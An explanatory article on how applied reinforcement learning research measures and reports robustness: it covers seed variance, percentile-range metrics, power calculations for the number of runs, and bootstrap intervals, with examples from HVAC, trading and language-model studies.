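# How applied reinforcement learning research evaluates and reports robustness

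## What a reinforcement learning result states, and four meanings of "robust"

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine learning methods for tasks that require a long series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. After every step, the program receives a number, called the reward, rather than the right answer. By trial and error, it shifts towards decisions that bring more reward in total. Many of the best-known early successes came in video games and simulated robots. Engineers now apply these methods to traffic signals, buildings, video streaming, chip layout, medical treatment and language models.

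The agent is the program that makes decisions, and the environment is everything it acts on. The agent chooses each action using a rule called the policy, which is now usually a neural network. Control engineers call the environment the plant and the agent the controller, and they minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

The standard mathematical description of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, defines it by five components: a set of states; a set of actions; a distribution over starting states; a reward function R(x, a); and a transition function P(x, a), which gives the probability of each possible next state after action a in state x. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state and action contain everything relevant to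 what happens next. In practice, the agent often has only partial observations of the state. For example, thermometers in a building measure the temperature of the air but not the heat stored in the concrete.

A heating and cooling system illustrates the components. Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, trained agents on a model of an eight-zone residential testbed in Morocco. The state is a list of 84 numbers, including the date and hour, the weather, the power drawn, and each zone's temperature, humidity and occupancy. Every ten minutes the agent chooses a heating and a cooling set point for each zone, 16 temperatures in all. The reward is a penalty equal to a weighted sum of the power used and the degrees by which zones stray outside 20–26 °C. EnergyPlus, a program that simulates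 building physics, computes the transitions. An episode, a complete stretch of interaction from a starting state to an end, lasts one simulated year and contains 52,560 decisions.

The return, the usual measure of performance, is the sum of the rewards collected in an episode. Most algorithms maximise a discounted version, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is just below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86. Published scores normally leave out the discount, so, as Castro points out, researchers evaluate agents on a somewhat different objective from the one the agents optimise.

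A training run is one complete training of an agent. It begins with a network whose weights are random numbers. The agent acts, mostly at random at first, and the algorithm uses the resulting states, actions and rewards to adjust the weights. This repeats until a budget of steps runs out. Chance enters through the initial weights, the exploratory actions and any noise in the environment. Its effects compound because the agent generates its own training data, so a lucky discovery early on changes the data it learns from later. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator, and runs with different seeds differ only by chance. Hyperparameters are the settings that the researcher fixes before training, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) or the size of the network.

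*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares an agent to one laboratory rat in a maze, and an algorithm whose hyperparameters all have values to a subspecies of rat. The algorithm produces many agents that are alike in general but differ in detail. A researcher who times one rat learns something about that rat. Applied papers make some claims about individual agents and others about the algorithms that produce them.

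An agent makes many errors while learning by trial and error, so training usually happens in a simulator, a program that imitates the building or the road. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) notes that exploration in an occupied building is costly, and cites a survey by Wang and Hong in which only 11% of the building-control studies had reached a real building. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) name two conditions that successful applications tend to share: ample access to the target environment or a faithful simulator, and an environment that changes little from one deployment to the next. Their example is the agent that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo, which trained entirely in simulation and then raced with its policy frozen. In digital health care, their own field, both conditions commonly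 fail.

### Applied studies and their rivals

Much reinforcement learning research compares algorithms. Researchers run two methods on shared benchmarks, such as a collection of old Atari games, to see which learns faster or scores higher. The games matter only as a way to compare the methods. An applied study instead makes a claim about a real-world task, for example that a junction would have shorter queues or a cooling plant would use less electricity. In *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning*, Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues (2024) call these two styles methods-driven and application-driven, and observe that application-driven research needs measures of success that fit the eventual use.

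The baseline, the method with which a new one is compared, also differs. In an application it is usually a conventional controller, such as a thermostat schedule, a fixed signal plan, or a rule written by an experienced engineer. *Building2Building* (2026), a benchmark for building control, scores an agent by dividing its return by that of a reactive controller of the kind common in real buildings. Rolnick and colleagues want every applied paper to include such classical approaches because they can be very effective.

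A conventional controller also has the advantage of already running the system. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) notes that a system's owners usually set a minimum level of performance before they try a new policy on it. Average return is a poor measure of whether a policy meets that level, because an owner may care most about the worst-served user or about safety limits, and a single total doesn't show how the policy trades energy against comfort.

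Some applied studies test their policies on real equipment. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by a team from DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane, reported energy savings of about 9% and 13% in live experiments at two sites. These results are evidence about the policies that ran at those two sites. Patterson and colleagues would distinguish this sort of demonstration, which needs only a system that works, from a scientific study, which aims to learn the properties of an algorithm. Both are useful, but a demonstration does not prove that the same method would succeed again.

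### What a typical result contains

Most papers present their main result as a learning curve or a table. A learning curve plots return against the amount of experience, with a line for the average of a few training runs and often a shaded band around it. A table lists final scores next to those of the baseline, in units such as kilowatt-hours or seconds of delay.

Ziadi and colleagues report a typical headline figure, an energy saving of 27.6%. One of their two agents used 6,034 kWh over the simulated year, compared with 8,330 kWh for a rule-based controller. The rule-based controller left a lot of room for improvement, since at least one zone was outside the comfort range 46.6% of the time. The energy-saving agent reduced this only to 37.8%. The other agent reduced it to 15.4% but saved only 2.4% of the energy. Training and evaluation both used typical-year weather data from the same town.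 The 27.6% is therefore the saving over one rule-based controller, in one model of one testbed, in weather similar to the training weather.

A reinforcement learning result can depend on the random seed. *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando, 2026) reports results for both of its seeds. In one of four simulated case studies, the agent decides when to charge and discharge a tank of chilled water. It cut the weekly cost by 7.8% with one seed and 4.0% with the other, relative to a plant without a tank. The better of two conventional rules cut it by 6.3%, so the learned controller beat the tuned rule on only one of the two seeds, and a paper that reported a single seed could have supported either conclusion. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one building, one climate, one tariff and one test period.

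Other omissions are more basic. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to computer security and found that only 27 fully defined the MDP. The state space was the component most often unclear, and without it another team cannot rebuild the task or vary it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts "What claim is being tested?" first in its reporting checklist, before the number of seeds and the training budget. This order is sensible because the claim determines which experiments a paper needs.

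### Four kinds of robustness

Researchers tend to call a result robust when they mean that it is more than an accident, but the word has no settled meaning. Rolnick and colleagues remark that adversarial robustness in machine learning, which concerns inputs chosen to cause errors, differs from the stability guarantees that engineers expect of a controlled machine. In reports of reinforcement learning results, the word covers at least four separate questions, which require different experiments to answer.

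| Kind of robustness | What changes | What stays fixed | New training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the seed | The random numbers | Algorithm, hyperparameters, environment | Yes |
| To hyperparameters | Learning rate, network size and similar settings | Algorithm, environment | Yes |
| To changed conditions | The environment, after training has ended | The trained policy | No |
| Across task instances | The building, the junction, the group of patients | The algorithm | Yes, on each instance |

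*MLToolBench* (2026), a paper on language-model agents that do machine learning work, uses "robustness" to mean robustness to the seed, and reports three repeated trainings under that heading. Castro uses the word for hyperparameters, and wants methods that are "robust to varying hyper-parameters". These two meanings are easy to confuse. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) note in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that variation across training runs may reflect seeds, implementation details or hyperparameters, depending on what the experimenter lets vary. A high score from one seed also doesn't show that the hyperparameter settings generally perform well. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023), some of the top-performing seeds came from unstable settings whose median performance was low.

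In the literature on robust reinforcement learning, "robust" mostly refers to performance under changed conditions. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a nominal environment, the one in which the policy was trained, and then disturbs what the agent observes, what its actions do, or how the environment responds. Any such difference between training and use is an environment shift. The paper also warns that robustness to one such shift does not necessarily extend to another.

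Robustness across task instances is about how widely a method works. A task instance is one fully specified version of a task, such as one junction with one level of traffic, and the task family is everything that the task's name covers, such as all the signalised junctions in a city. *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that methods often rank quite differently on a family than on a few selected instances. A new building can test different kinds of robustness. For example, one test in *Building2Building* trains on retail stores and evaluates on warehouses. Using the trained policy unchanged tests its robustness to a changed condition, though a drastic one, while training a new policy in the warehouse tests the method across instances.

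### An invented example

Suppose a team trains a controller for one simulated office and reports that it uses 12% less energy than the building's fixed schedule, on average over five runs. This example and all the figures that follow are invented.

The team trains twenty more times with new seeds, and every policy saves between 11% and 13%, so the result is robust to the seed. But all twenty-five runs used the same learning rate, staff schedule and building, so they could not show how the saving depends on any of these. The team found the learning rate after a long search, and at half that rate the saving drops to 2%. The simulated staff go home at five every day, so all the policies may have learned to shut off the cooling at four, and if the staff stay until seven, the rooms overheat. The office also has thick concrete floors that hold the cool of the night. A light steel building doesn't,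 and a controller trained there from scratch saves nothing.

Suppose instead that the saving is robust to hyperparameters, meaning the average stays near 12% at any reasonable learning rate or network size the team tries. Single runs at each setting could still range from 0% to 24%, which is a problem for an owner who will get only one run. The trick at four o'clock and the concrete floors would also be unchanged.

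Robustness to changed conditions is a property of a single trained policy. Suppose the team picks its best network, freezes it, and finds that it keeps its 12% through a heatwave, a faulty sensor and a month of late working. That gives the office's owner most of what they need. But the network may be the only success among thirty seeds, at the only learning rate that worked, and its robustness is no evidence that training would succeed in the steel building next door.

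Success across instances does not establish the other kinds of robustness either. The team could retrain in forty buildings and save about 12% in nearly all of them, after tuning the learning rate separately for each building and keeping the best of ten seeds each time. Each policy might still fit its building's timetable so closely that a change in working hours would eliminate the savings.

Real measurements also show that a method's lead can be consistent across seeds but shrink on unfamiliar tasks. In *MLToolBench*, the new training method succeeded on 68.7% of tasks of the kind used in training, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points across three seeds, against 47.9% for a simpler form of reinforcement learning. All the runs started from the same partly trained model, so less could vary between seeds than in training from scratch. On tasks outside the training distribution, the seeds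 agreed almost as well, but the new method scored 48.0% and the simpler one 43.0%. Running more seeds on the familiar tasks would not have revealed that the lead fell from about 21 points to 5 on the unfamiliar ones.

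## Variation between training runs

Two runs of the same algorithm, with the same environment and hyperparameters, can produce one policy that works well and another that has learned nothing. Run-to-run variation is the spread of performance across runs that differ only by chance. It can make equally good methods look different in a comparison, and anyone who will use only one of the trained policies risks getting a poor one.

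### Where the variation comes from

*Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone, 2018) lists five common sources of randomness: the initial weights, the exploratory actions, the environment, the batches of training data and the graphics processor (GPU). The batches vary because many algorithms store past experience and draw a random sample of it for each update. A GPU splits a long sum among parallel units and may add the parts in a different order each time, which can change the last digits of the total because computers round their results.

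Deep Q-learning (DQN) is an algorithm that estimates the return each action will lead to. The team wrote a version that let them control each source of variation separately. When they fixed every source, separate runs produced identical weights. They then trained groups of five networks on the Atari game Breakout, leaving one source free at a time, and found that a single source could substantially change the agent's performance.

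Two agents that initially differ only in the last digit of one weight can eventually choose different actions when the choice is close. They then collect different training data, which pushes their later choices further apart. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a cascading effect. Tiny changes can also affect ordinary deep learning, where the dataset is fixed. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) describes experiments by Summers and Dinneen in which changing one weight by the smallest amount the machine could represent led to substantial differences in the trained models.

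Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable only if the hardware and software are deterministic too. *GzDRL* (2026) describes a robot simulator built to be deterministic. Five runs of Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, had coinciding learning curves when they shared a seed and widely scattered ones when they did not. In *Beyond Model Capacity*, Lin, Yeh and Kao (2026) trained PPO to choose among 103 Taiwanese shares. When they repeated one seed five times on the same device, the test return relative to a passive portfolio ranged from −83% to +307%, a spread 70% as wide as that across all 100 of their seeds. They trace the difference to the order of arithmetic on the GPU. They also suggest, but did not measure, that their design amplifies the difference, because the agent holds only the 15 shares it scores highest and a change in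 the last digit of a score can decide which share comes fifteenth.

In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) trained an agent to control simulated robots from camera images, using 40 seeds per task. On a walking task, most runs ended with similar scores, but several failed early and never recovered. To test whether the starting conditions caused these failures, they trained pairs of runs that shared their initial weights and initial random experience but differed in all other randomness. The scores within a pair were almost uncorrelated, so unlucky initial weights or early experience could not explain the failures.

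They traced the variation to the network's design. The network's last step squeezes each raw output into the range from −1 to 1. When a raw output is very large, the action sits at the limit and hardly responds to changes in the weights, so the algorithm receives almost no signal about how to adjust them. All the runs seemed to start this way, and most recovered. Rescaling the features in the network's second-to-last layer to a fixed length prevents the problem. Combined with other changes, this cut the standard deviation across 21 tasks by a factor of more than three and raised the average return. At least some of the variation between runs therefore comes from design flaws that can be fixed.

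### Two averages of the same algorithm

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known demonstration of the problem. The paper studied four algorithms, TRPO, DDPG, PPO and ACKTR, on simulated robots, but its experiment on seeds used only TRPO. The team trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a two-legged simulated runner, changing only the random seed, and divided the runs into two groups of five. The average learning curves of the two groups looked like the curves of two different methods, and the difference was statistically significant in a t-test (p = 0.0016).

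Both groups came from the same algorithm, so the significant difference between them was a false positive. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and the published figure shows one of them, so the experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often. The result was still a serious warning, because comparisons based on five runs or fewer were normal at the time.

A trained policy's score also varies from one episode to the next. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained three algorithms with ten seeds each on five Atari games, then had every trained agent play 100 games. On Breakout, the scores covered nearly the whole range possible on the first level. The conventional summary, 209.3 ± 3.2, suggests a much narrower spread because 3.2 is a standard error. If it covers all 1,000 games, the standard deviation is about 100. On Q\*bert, individual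 agents trained with one of the algorithms had score distributions with two peaks, and scores near the overall average of 2,425 were among the rarest. On Space Invaders, two peaks appeared only when the researchers pooled the agents' scores, which suggests differences between seeds.

Testing an agent on more games measures that agent more precisely, but estimating how much agents differ between training runs requires more runs. On the tasks that Bjorck and colleagues studied, noise from testing on a limited number of episodes was small compared with the differences between runs. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) also distinguishes the variation that comes from which maps the test includes, in environments where maps are randomly generated.

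### Standard deviation, standard error and percentile range

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured these differences by training PPO and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), another common algorithm, 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a humanoid walk. A PPO run lasted 10 million steps and a SAC run 1 million. They scored each run by its average return over all training episodes, so a run that learns slowly scores lower than one that learns quickly, even if both end with equally good policies.

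Only about 32% of the resulting score distributions were compatible with a normal distribution (a bell curve) under a standard statistical test. Many of the others had a long tail on one side or two peaks. On pendulum-swingup, a task in which a motor must swing a hanging pendulum upright, 30% of the PPO runs failed and scored around zero.

In an invented example with the same failure rate, an algorithm can score between 0 and 1,000, and out of 100 runs, 70 score 800 and 30 score 0. The usual summaries hide this split between successful and failed runs.

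The mean score is 560, but no run scored close to that. An algorithm that scored 560 on every run would have the same mean without the risk of a much lower score.

The standard deviation measures how far runs typically lie from the mean. Here it is √(0.7 × 240² + 0.3 × 560²), or about 367, which is large enough to show that the runs differ a lot, but not how. Readers used to the bell curve expect about two thirds of runs to lie within one standard deviation of the mean, here between 193 and 927. That range includes scores above 800, which no run reached, and leaves out all 30 failures.

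The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 367/√100, or about 37. It indicates how far the reported mean of 560 may be from the average of an unlimited number of runs. A chart with this error bar would show a narrow band from 523 to 597, making the algorithm look dependable. But error bars on a mean do not show the risk of a single run. With 10,000 runs, the standard error would fall below 4, but the next run would still have a 30% chance of failing.

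Other kinds of average don't solve this. The median is 800, which doesn't reflect the failures at all. The interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores, is 720, because 25 of the 30 failures fall in the bottom quarter, which it drops.

Tanaka and Mahmood propose reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles, which spans the middle 90% of runs. To compare tasks with different scales, they divide it by the range of possible scores:

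(95th percentile − 5th percentile) / (maximum score − minimum score)

In the invented example, the 5th percentile is 0 and the 95th is 800, so the result is 80%. For tasks without a known maximum and minimum, the researchers use the highest and lowest returns from their own experiments.

This measure can also miss rare failures. If only 4 of the 100 runs had failed, both percentiles would be 800 and the range would be zero. Tanaka and Mahmood concede that 90% is a compromise without a theoretical basis, and that accurate percentiles require many runs, which is impractical for large language models. The range also needs to be reported with the median, because an algorithm that fails every time has a range of zero.

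They criticize learning curves for a similar reason. The usual curve averages all the runs at each step, so if 70 runs succeed and 30 fail, it doesn't match any individual run. They prefer to draw every run faintly and highlight the ones at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

One of their case studies tested the rescaling that Bjorck and colleagues recommend, alone and together with LayerNorm, a related adjustment to every layer. These changes generally narrowed the range or raised the median for PPO, but for SAC the range mostly stayed the same or widened. All versions kept their default hyperparameters, so a retuned SAC might respond better.

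Another case study compared PPO and SAC with TD-MPC and its successor TD-MPC2, which learn a model of the environment and use it to plan. The scores below are percentages of the maximum, averaged over 48 tasks. The range is averaged over only 21 of those tasks, so it differs from the gap between the percentile columns. The researchers left out every task on which at least one algorithm's 95th-percentile run scored below 200 out of 1,000.

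| Algorithm | Steps per run | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Range, 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 million | 20.6 | 28.9 | 35.1 | 29.3 |
| SAC | 1 million | 22.2 | 26.4 | 32.6 | 19.9 |
| TD-MPC | 500,000 | 33.7 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 12.0 |
| TD-MPC2 | 500,000 | 32.6 | 40.7 | 44.8 | 18.2 |

TD-MPC varied least and used a twentieth as much experience as PPO. TD-MPC2 has a slightly higher median, but its range is 1.5 times as wide as TD-MPC's, a difference that a table of averages would not show. Even TD-MPC's 12% is well above the 5% that Tanaka and Mahmood treat as reasonable, which was the largest value in their own supervised-learning experiments, such as image classification. On 17 of the 48 tasks, TD-MPC's 95th-percentile run scored below 200.

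In a comparison on five Atari games, Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN, raised the average median from DQN's 23% to 57%. Even a poor Rainbow run beat a good DQN run, since Rainbow's 5th percentile was 49% and DQN's 95th was 28%. But Rainbow's runs varied almost as much as DQN's, with a range of 14% compared with 17%.

### Training many agents and deploying the best

A practitioner could object that this variation hardly matters, because a team can train many agents and deploy the best one. In the invented example, the chance that five runs all fail is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. In a simulator, failed runs waste only computer time.

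The objection holds when a reliable validation test can identify a good policy before anyone depends on it. It is easy to distinguish a policy that scores 800 from one that scores 0, but choosing among similar policies is harder because the highest score on a noisy test is partly due to luck. If ten policies all have a true average of 500 and the test error has a standard deviation of 50, the highest of the ten scores will be about 577 on average. Clary and colleagues explain that this bias grows with more candidates and shorter tests, and that selection can favour erratic policies over good ones. One of their remedies is to test the winner again and use the new scores.

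A validation test can also fail because conditions change between the test and actual use. Lin and colleagues ranked their share-trading agents by performance on data from 2022 to 2024, kept the best quarter, and checked how they did from January 2025 to July 2026. With the original hyperparameters, 13 of the 25 selected agents beat an equal-weight portfolio, and the median return of all 25 was 47 percentage points above the portfolio's. Tuning raised the validation scores, but only 9 of the 25 agents selected after it beat the portfolio, and their median return was 76 points below the portfolio's. The rank correlation between validation and test scores fell from 0.25 to 0.02, so selecting agents by validation score became little better than selecting them at random.

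The objection fails entirely when the agent learns on the real system. When a heating controller learns in an occupied building, its mistakes affect the occupants, and the owner cannot repeat the winter with another seed. Tests can identify a failed run only after it has done harm. Tanaka and Mahmood consider this a main reason why variation matters more in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, where training usually happens offline and a developer can discard a bad model.

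A related problem is that some papers report only their best runs. Henderson and colleagues cite papers that selected the top few of several trials, and criticise reporting the maximum return. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) also notes that some papers average only the best-performing runs. A milder practice, which Nagarajan and colleagues describe as common, is to take the best network saved during each run and average these networks' scores.

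A best-of-five score fairly describes a procedure that trains five agents and keeps the best one, provided that the paper states this and allows the baseline five attempts too. Without that information, the score misleads anyone who will train only once. The algorithm in the invented example would almost always have a best-of-five score of 800, and would appear to beat an algorithm that scores 700 every time. For someone who trains only once, the steady algorithm is the better choice because its expected score is 700, compared with 560 for the other.

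### Effects that change sign in language models

Training a language model is expensive, so researchers often compare reward functions using one run of each. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) repeated their runs and found an effect that changed sign between runs. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to decide when an assistant should speak in a group conversation. The model writes its reasoning before it decides, and they wanted to know whether the content of that reasoning influences the decision.

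One experiment tested whether the content of a model's reasoning affects its decisions. It compared how many decisions changed when the reasoning was cut off halfway with how many changed when neutral text of the same length was substituted. The content matters if half of the real reasoning preserves more decisions than the neutral text does. Before reinforcement learning, the neutral text changed 40.3% of decisions and the cut changed 27.7%, a gap of 12.6 percentage points.

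After training with a reward for correct decisions, the gap was +4.6 points with one seed, −7.0 with another and +11.0 with a third, each statistically significant on its own. A team that had trained only the second model could have reported a negative effect with p = 0.0015. The test was valid for that model, whose gap would probably persist on further conversations, but testing it on more conversations would provide no information about what another training run would produce. Mendi and Bent therefore treat the run, not the test example, as the unit of evidence when they compare rewards. They also tried a reward with a bonus for decisions that depended on the reasoning, which gave gaps of +8.0, +11.0 and +6.3. The gap was larger with the bonus in the first two pairs of runs and larger with the plain reward in the third.

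In other studies, changing the seed reversed small differences between methods but not larger ones. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares a new training method with GRPO, a standard algorithm that scores each answer against others to the same question. On competition mathematics, the new method's single-attempt success rate differed from GRPO's by −0.1, +1.0 and −0.5 points over three seeds, and the main experiment used the seed with +1.0. With 256 attempts per problem, the new method led by 2.3 to 4.4 points with every seed. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares three reward functions over three seeds. At equal training length, the best two averaged 0.307 and 0.305, and their order reversed with one of the seeds. The weakest averaged 0.271 and came last with all three.

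## How many runs a comparison needs

A claim that method A beats method B is about each method's average over all its possible runs, but researchers see only a few of those runs. The average of those few differs from the true average by chance, a difference called sampling error. The two groups of TRPO runs in Henderson and colleagues' experiment differed only because of sampling error.

A comparison can produce a false positive, which is a reported difference between equally good methods, or a false negative, which is a real difference that the researchers miss. Researchers limit false positives with a significance test, which computes the p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the true averages were equal. They report a difference when p falls below a threshold α, usually 0.05. At that threshold, 5% of comparisons between equally good methods give a false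 positive if the test's assumptions hold. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size, and the usual target is 80%.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer made an early case for power calculations in reinforcement learning in *How Many Random Seeds?*, with examples of a false positive and a false negative. They first compared two groups of five runs on HalfCheetah and found a significant difference (p = 0.031), although both groups used identical code for DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions such as joint torques. They then compared two DDPG variants, one that explores by adding noise to its actions and one that adds noise to its network's weights. With five runs each, the averages were 3,523 and 4,905, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.1). They calculated that a test with five runs per variant would miss a true gap of this size 51% of the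 time, and a test with ten runs 19% of the time. With ten runs each, the difference was significant (p = 0.0037).

### The power formula

The number of runs that each method needs is approximately

n = 2(z_α/2 + z_β)²σ² / Δ²

where

- n is the number of runs per method;
- Δ is the smallest true difference between the averages that the researchers want to detect;
- σ is the standard deviation of scores across runs of one method, assumed equal for both methods;
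- α is the accepted rate of false positives, and z_α/2 is the point on a standard bell curve with a share α/2 of the curve above it, which is 1.96 for α = 0.05;
- β is the accepted rate of false negatives, so the power is 1 − β, and z_β is the point with a share β above it, which is 0.84 for 80% power.

The average of n runs has variance σ²/n, so the gap between two averages has variance 2σ²/n and standard error σ√(2/n). The gap is significant at α = 0.05 when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Observed gaps scatter around the true gap Δ, so for 80% of them to exceed this threshold, Δ must lie 0.84 standard errors above it. Setting Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives n ≈ 15.7σ²/Δ².

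*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) applies the formula to language models whose accuracy varies across seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The last column below adapts the calculation to a baseline that does not vary between runs.

| True gain | Runs per method | Runs against a fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 8 |
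| 3 points | 44 | 22 |
| 2 points | 99 | 50 |

Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed, and a comparison that can detect a 2-point gain needs 198 training runs in total. Applied studies can often use fewer. A thermostat schedule, for example, has no random seed, so if both controllers face the same simulated year, only the learned one varies from run to run. The factor of 2 then disappears, and half as many runs are enough.

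The σ in the formula has to come from independent training runs, so Verma warns against using the fluctuation between checkpoints of one run or the uncertainty from a limited set of test questions instead. Reducing σ can also take less compute than adding runs. In one of Verma's experiments, a model with 4-bit weights had about a third of the standard deviation of the 16-bit version. Since n depends on σ², the number of runs needed fell from 56 to about 7.

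Another way to reduce the variance is to train both methods with the same seeds and analyse the difference for each seed. The formula then becomes n = (z_α/2 + z_β)²V / Δ², where V is the variance of those differences. Pairing helps only if a seed that is good for one method tends to be good for the other. If the scores are uncorrelated, V equals 2σ² and there is no gain. Bjorck and colleagues paired robot-control runs by initial weights and early experience, and the paired runs were almost uncorrelated, so researchers should measure the benefit before relying on it.

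The number of runs needed also depends on the score being compared. *Memory or a Clock?* compared agents with and without memory on a small grid-world task, using 30 shared seeds and testing every trained network three more times. About ten paired seeds would be enough to detect a 10-point gap in the final success rate. About a hundred would be needed for a yes-or-no measure of whether the agent had learned the task, defined as at least 75% success at two consecutive checkpoints. Test noise accounted for 76% of the variation in that yes-or-no result, because a few episodes could decide whether a run near the threshold passed.

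### Where the assumptions fail

The formula treats σ as known, but researchers usually estimate it from a pilot study, and small pilots tend to underestimate it. In one example from *How Many Random Seeds?*, the formula gives 17 runs with the correct σ, but only 7 with an unlucky but plausible estimate from a five-run pilot. The paper recommends a pilot of at least 20 runs, and then more runs than the formula gives. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of about 10, which takes less compute but leaves more uncertainty about σ.

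The formula also relies on average scores following a bell curve. Averages of many runs roughly do, even when single runs do not, but averages of five runs may not if the scores are skewed or two-peaked, as is common in reinforcement learning. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, simulated comparisons between equally good algorithms and counted the false positives at a nominal rate of 5%. When one algorithm had bell-shaped scores and the other had skewed scores with twice the standard deviation, tests of the average gave about 10% false positives, even with large samples.

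Researchers often switch to the Mann-Whitney test for such data because it uses only the ranks of the scores. In these simulations it did worse. When one set of scores was skewed and the other symmetric, its false positive rate rose with the number of runs. The test responds to any systematic difference in ranks, so with enough runs it detects a difference in the distributions' shapes, which a researcher may mistake for a difference in their medians.

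The tests worked better on real scores. Colas and colleagues ran SAC and another algorithm, TD3, 192 times each on HalfCheetah, and found only a small increase in false positives for one of the tests. SAC's average score was 0.93 standard deviations higher. Detecting that gap with 80% power took between 10 and 20 runs, depending on the test, which is close to the 19 runs given by the formula.

Simulation can estimate how many runs a comparison needs without assuming that scores follow a bell curve. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) used one to investigate why a five-seed comparison showed no significant difference between its method and four baselines. The researchers drew artificial samples from the observed scores, multiplied the baseline's values by 1.5 to create a known difference, and applied their test 4,000 times. The test detected the difference 33% of the time with five seeds,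 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen. When they ran fifteen real seeds, the difference was significant against every baseline. The simulation resampled only five observed scores per method, so it may have left out rare kinds of run.

### Intervals and averages over many tasks

Researchers usually condense a benchmark's scores on many tasks into one number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) proposed tools for doing this with few runs per task. Its main example was Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which an agent may take only 100,000 steps per game, about two hours of play.

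The researchers put the games on a common scale, where 0 is the score of random play and 1 is that of a human player. They then summarise all the scores with the interquartile mean. With ten runs on each of 26 games, this means sorting the 260 scores, dropping the lowest 65 and the highest 65, and averaging the remaining 130. An ordinary mean can depend heavily on a few games with enormous scores. The median over games can be too insensitive, since an agent could score zero on almost half the games without changing it.

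The next step is to calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range produced by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The bootstrap estimates this range by resampling. For each game, a program draws ten scores at random from the ten observed, with replacement, so some runs may appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the interquartile mean of the resulting 260 scores and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of these means form the interval. The bootstrap is "stratified" because it resamples within each game, which keeps every game equally represented.

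The bootstrap does not assume that scores follow a bell curve, but it can only resample the runs researchers already have. The invented algorithm in the previous section scores 800 in 70% of runs and 0 in the rest, so five runs all succeed with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%. When they do, every resample averages 800, and the interval shrinks to a single point, far above the true average of 560. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer repeatedly split 42 runs of the same algorithm, DDPG, into groups, so any difference a test found was a false positive. With groups of five, a bootstrap test gave about 10% false positives, compared with slightly more than 5% for a version of the t-test.

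A performance profile plots, for each possible score τ, the fraction of runs that score above τ, averaged over the tasks. The invented algorithm's profile would stay at 70% up to a score of 800 and then fall to zero, which makes obvious the failures that an average hides. If one method's curve is above another's everywhere, that method is better at every threshold. If the curves cross, the better choice depends on the score the user needs.

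The last tool is the probability of improvement, the chance that a random run of method A beats a random run of method B on a randomly chosen task. With ten runs of each method, there are 100 pairs per task. The estimate is the share of pairs that A wins, counting a tie as half a win, averaged over the tasks. A value of 50% means that neither method tends to win. The probability of improvement doesn't measure the size of each win. For example, the invented algorithm wins 70% of pairs against one that always scores 700, although the invented algorithm's average is 140 points lower.

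Agarwal and colleagues tested these tools by training several algorithms 100 times on every Atari 100k game, and their results undermined some published conclusions. DER and OTR both adapt Rainbow to short training. Published median scores had ranked OTR higher, but the larger experiment did not support that ranking. The reported gains of two newer methods, CURL and SUNRISE, over DER came mostly from different scoring rules, such as reporting the best score reached during training instead of the final one. More runs would not have corrected this second error, because the algorithms would still have been scored differently.

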